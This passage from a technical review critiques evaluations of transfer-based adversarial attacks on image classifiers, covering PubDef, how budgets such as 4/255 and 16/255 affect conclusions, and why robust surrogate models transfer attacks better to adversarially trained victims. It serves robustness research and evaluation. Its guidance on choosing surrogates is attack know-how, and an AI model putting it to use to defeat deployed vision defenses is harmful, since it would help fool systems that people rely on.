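where πᵢ sets the weight of that surrogate. Sitawarin and colleagues sort the public models by how their creators trained them, then take one from each group. For ImageNet they used three surrogates: an ordinary model, an adversarially trained one, and one trained to withstand corruptions such as blur. (Zhao and colleagues write that PubDef trains on 24 public models, but 24 is the number used to test it.)

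The test combined those 24 models with 11 attacks. On ImageNet, PubDef had an accuracy of 78.6% on clean images and 63.0% under the most successful combination of model and attack. The corresponding figures for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 were 63.0% and 36.2%. Zhao and colleagues report that the original ImageNet test used a perturbation budget of 4/255.

The comparison with the adversarially trained model is probably unfair, because the 24 public models include an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from the same 2020 paper as the baseline. If they are the same network, the baseline faced a white-box attack and PubDef did not. The baseline's 36.2% accuracy fits this explanation, since it is close to the 37.89% that the DiffPure paper reports for a ResNet-50 from that 2020 paper under AutoAttack at 4/255. On CIFAR-10, where the baseline does not appear among the public models, PubDef's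 lead is smaller but still large, at 88.6% to 68.8%.

The 63.0% is also the accuracy under a single attack chosen for the whole test set. Sitawarin and colleagues allow the attacker to submit more than one image, so an attacker could try several of the 264 combinations on the same picture. Per-image worst-case accuracy would account for this, and it can't be higher than 63.0%.

### PubDef at 16/255

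Zhao and colleagues attacked PubDef at 16/255 and acknowledge that their figures are not comparable with the original ones. PubDef's clean error on their images is 4.6%. The table compares PubDef's error rates with those of an undefended network.

| Attack | PubDef | Undefended Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 48.7% | 43.6% |
| DI | 85.5% | 69.8% |
| CDA | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| GAPF | 99.3% | 99.2% |

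These results refute any claim that PubDef resists transfer attacks in general. At this budget, it does no better than an undefended network of a different type, though it may be easier to attack because it has the same architecture as the ResNet-50 surrogate. It isn't a reliable defense when attackers can use visible noise.

They don't refute the result at 4/255. Unless someone publishes a trained generator, the two generators also fall outside PubDef's threat model, because the attacker has to train them. DI and PGD need no training, so for those attacks the test differs from the original claim mainly in its larger budget.

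Athalye and colleagues tested each defense under its own threat model because adversarial images that violate the threat model are often easy to find and don't show whether the original claim was correct. A fair challenge to PubDef would use new attacks or new public surrogates and keep perturbations within 4/255. In Sitawarin and colleagues' own tests, PubDef's accuracy fell from 70.6% against the attacks used in training to 63.0% against the rest.

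### Choosing surrogates for a robust victim

How much an evaluator can learn from a transfer test depends on the surrogates. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, most attacks from ordinary surrogates barely raise the error of the adversarially trained victim AT, but RFA, which uses a robust surrogate, reaches 62.0% on AT and 69.4% on DiffPure. The attacks used a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the budget AT was trained against, so these rates don't disprove AT's robustness at 8/255. But they do show that an evaluator using only ordinary surrogates would have missed most of the transferable errors.

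Sitawarin and colleagues found something similar when they left one type of surrogate out of PubDef's training on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under the strongest attack fell from 88.6% to 60.1% without the model trained against L2 perturbations, and to 56.9% without the corruption-trained model. In each case the strongest attack came from the omitted type. A test that omitted the same type would not have revealed the weakness, so the surrogates used for testing should cover several training methods as well as several architectures.

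*Defense That Attacks* is the most systematic comparison of ordinary and robust surrogates. Awad and colleagues adversarially trained 36 architectures and compared them with ordinary versions of the same networks. The transfer test used four small architectures as surrogates and eight large ones as victims, with ordinary and robust versions of each. They used MIG to attack 2,000 ImageNet validation images with perturbations of up to 16/255. MIG combines momentum with gradients averaged along a path from a black image to the attacked one.

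The table shows mean victim accuracy. The clean row is an average of the published figures for the eight victims.

| Surrogates | Ordinary victims | Adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|
| None, clean images | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Attacks from ordinary surrogates reduced the robust victims' accuracy by about a quarter from its clean level, while attacks from robust surrogates reduced it by about four-fifths. The difference was consistent across architectures, and for robust victims, even the least successful pairing with a robust surrogate was more successful than the best pairing with an ordinary one.

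Robust surrogates have a smaller advantage on ordinary victims, and ordinary surrogates can work better when the surrogate and victim are closely related. Attacks generated on an ordinary EfficientNet-B0 reduce the larger EfficientNet-B7's accuracy to 14.35%, while attacks generated on the robust version reduce it to 22.90%. An evaluator testing an undefended model should therefore include an ordinary surrogate closely related to that model.

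Awad and colleagues suggest that robust models rely on the same meaningful parts of an object, such as an animal's head and legs, so a perturbation that disrupts those parts fools many of these models. They offer as evidence maps of which pixels influenced each model's answer, but the maps cover only a few examples and don't show whether disrupting those parts causes the transfer.

They also warn that adversarial training could protect one model while giving attackers a better surrogate for attacking others. That risk depends on the model's weights becoming public. Attackers can already download many robust models, including the 12 that Sitawarin and colleagues used for each dataset, so one more may not help them much.

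The large attack budget limits what can be concluded from the study about the defenses. Awad and colleagues trained their models against perturbations of 2/255 but ran the transfer test at 16/255. White-box PGD at 5/255 already reduces the eight robust victims to about 10% accuracy on average, below the 13.16% that remains after the transfer attack at 16/255. The transfer attack therefore provides no evidence of masked gradients. Shared weaknesses may matter far less near the budgets at which defenders claim robustness, since PGD images rarely transferred between robust classifiers at 4/255 in the July 2026 study of shared vulnerabilities.
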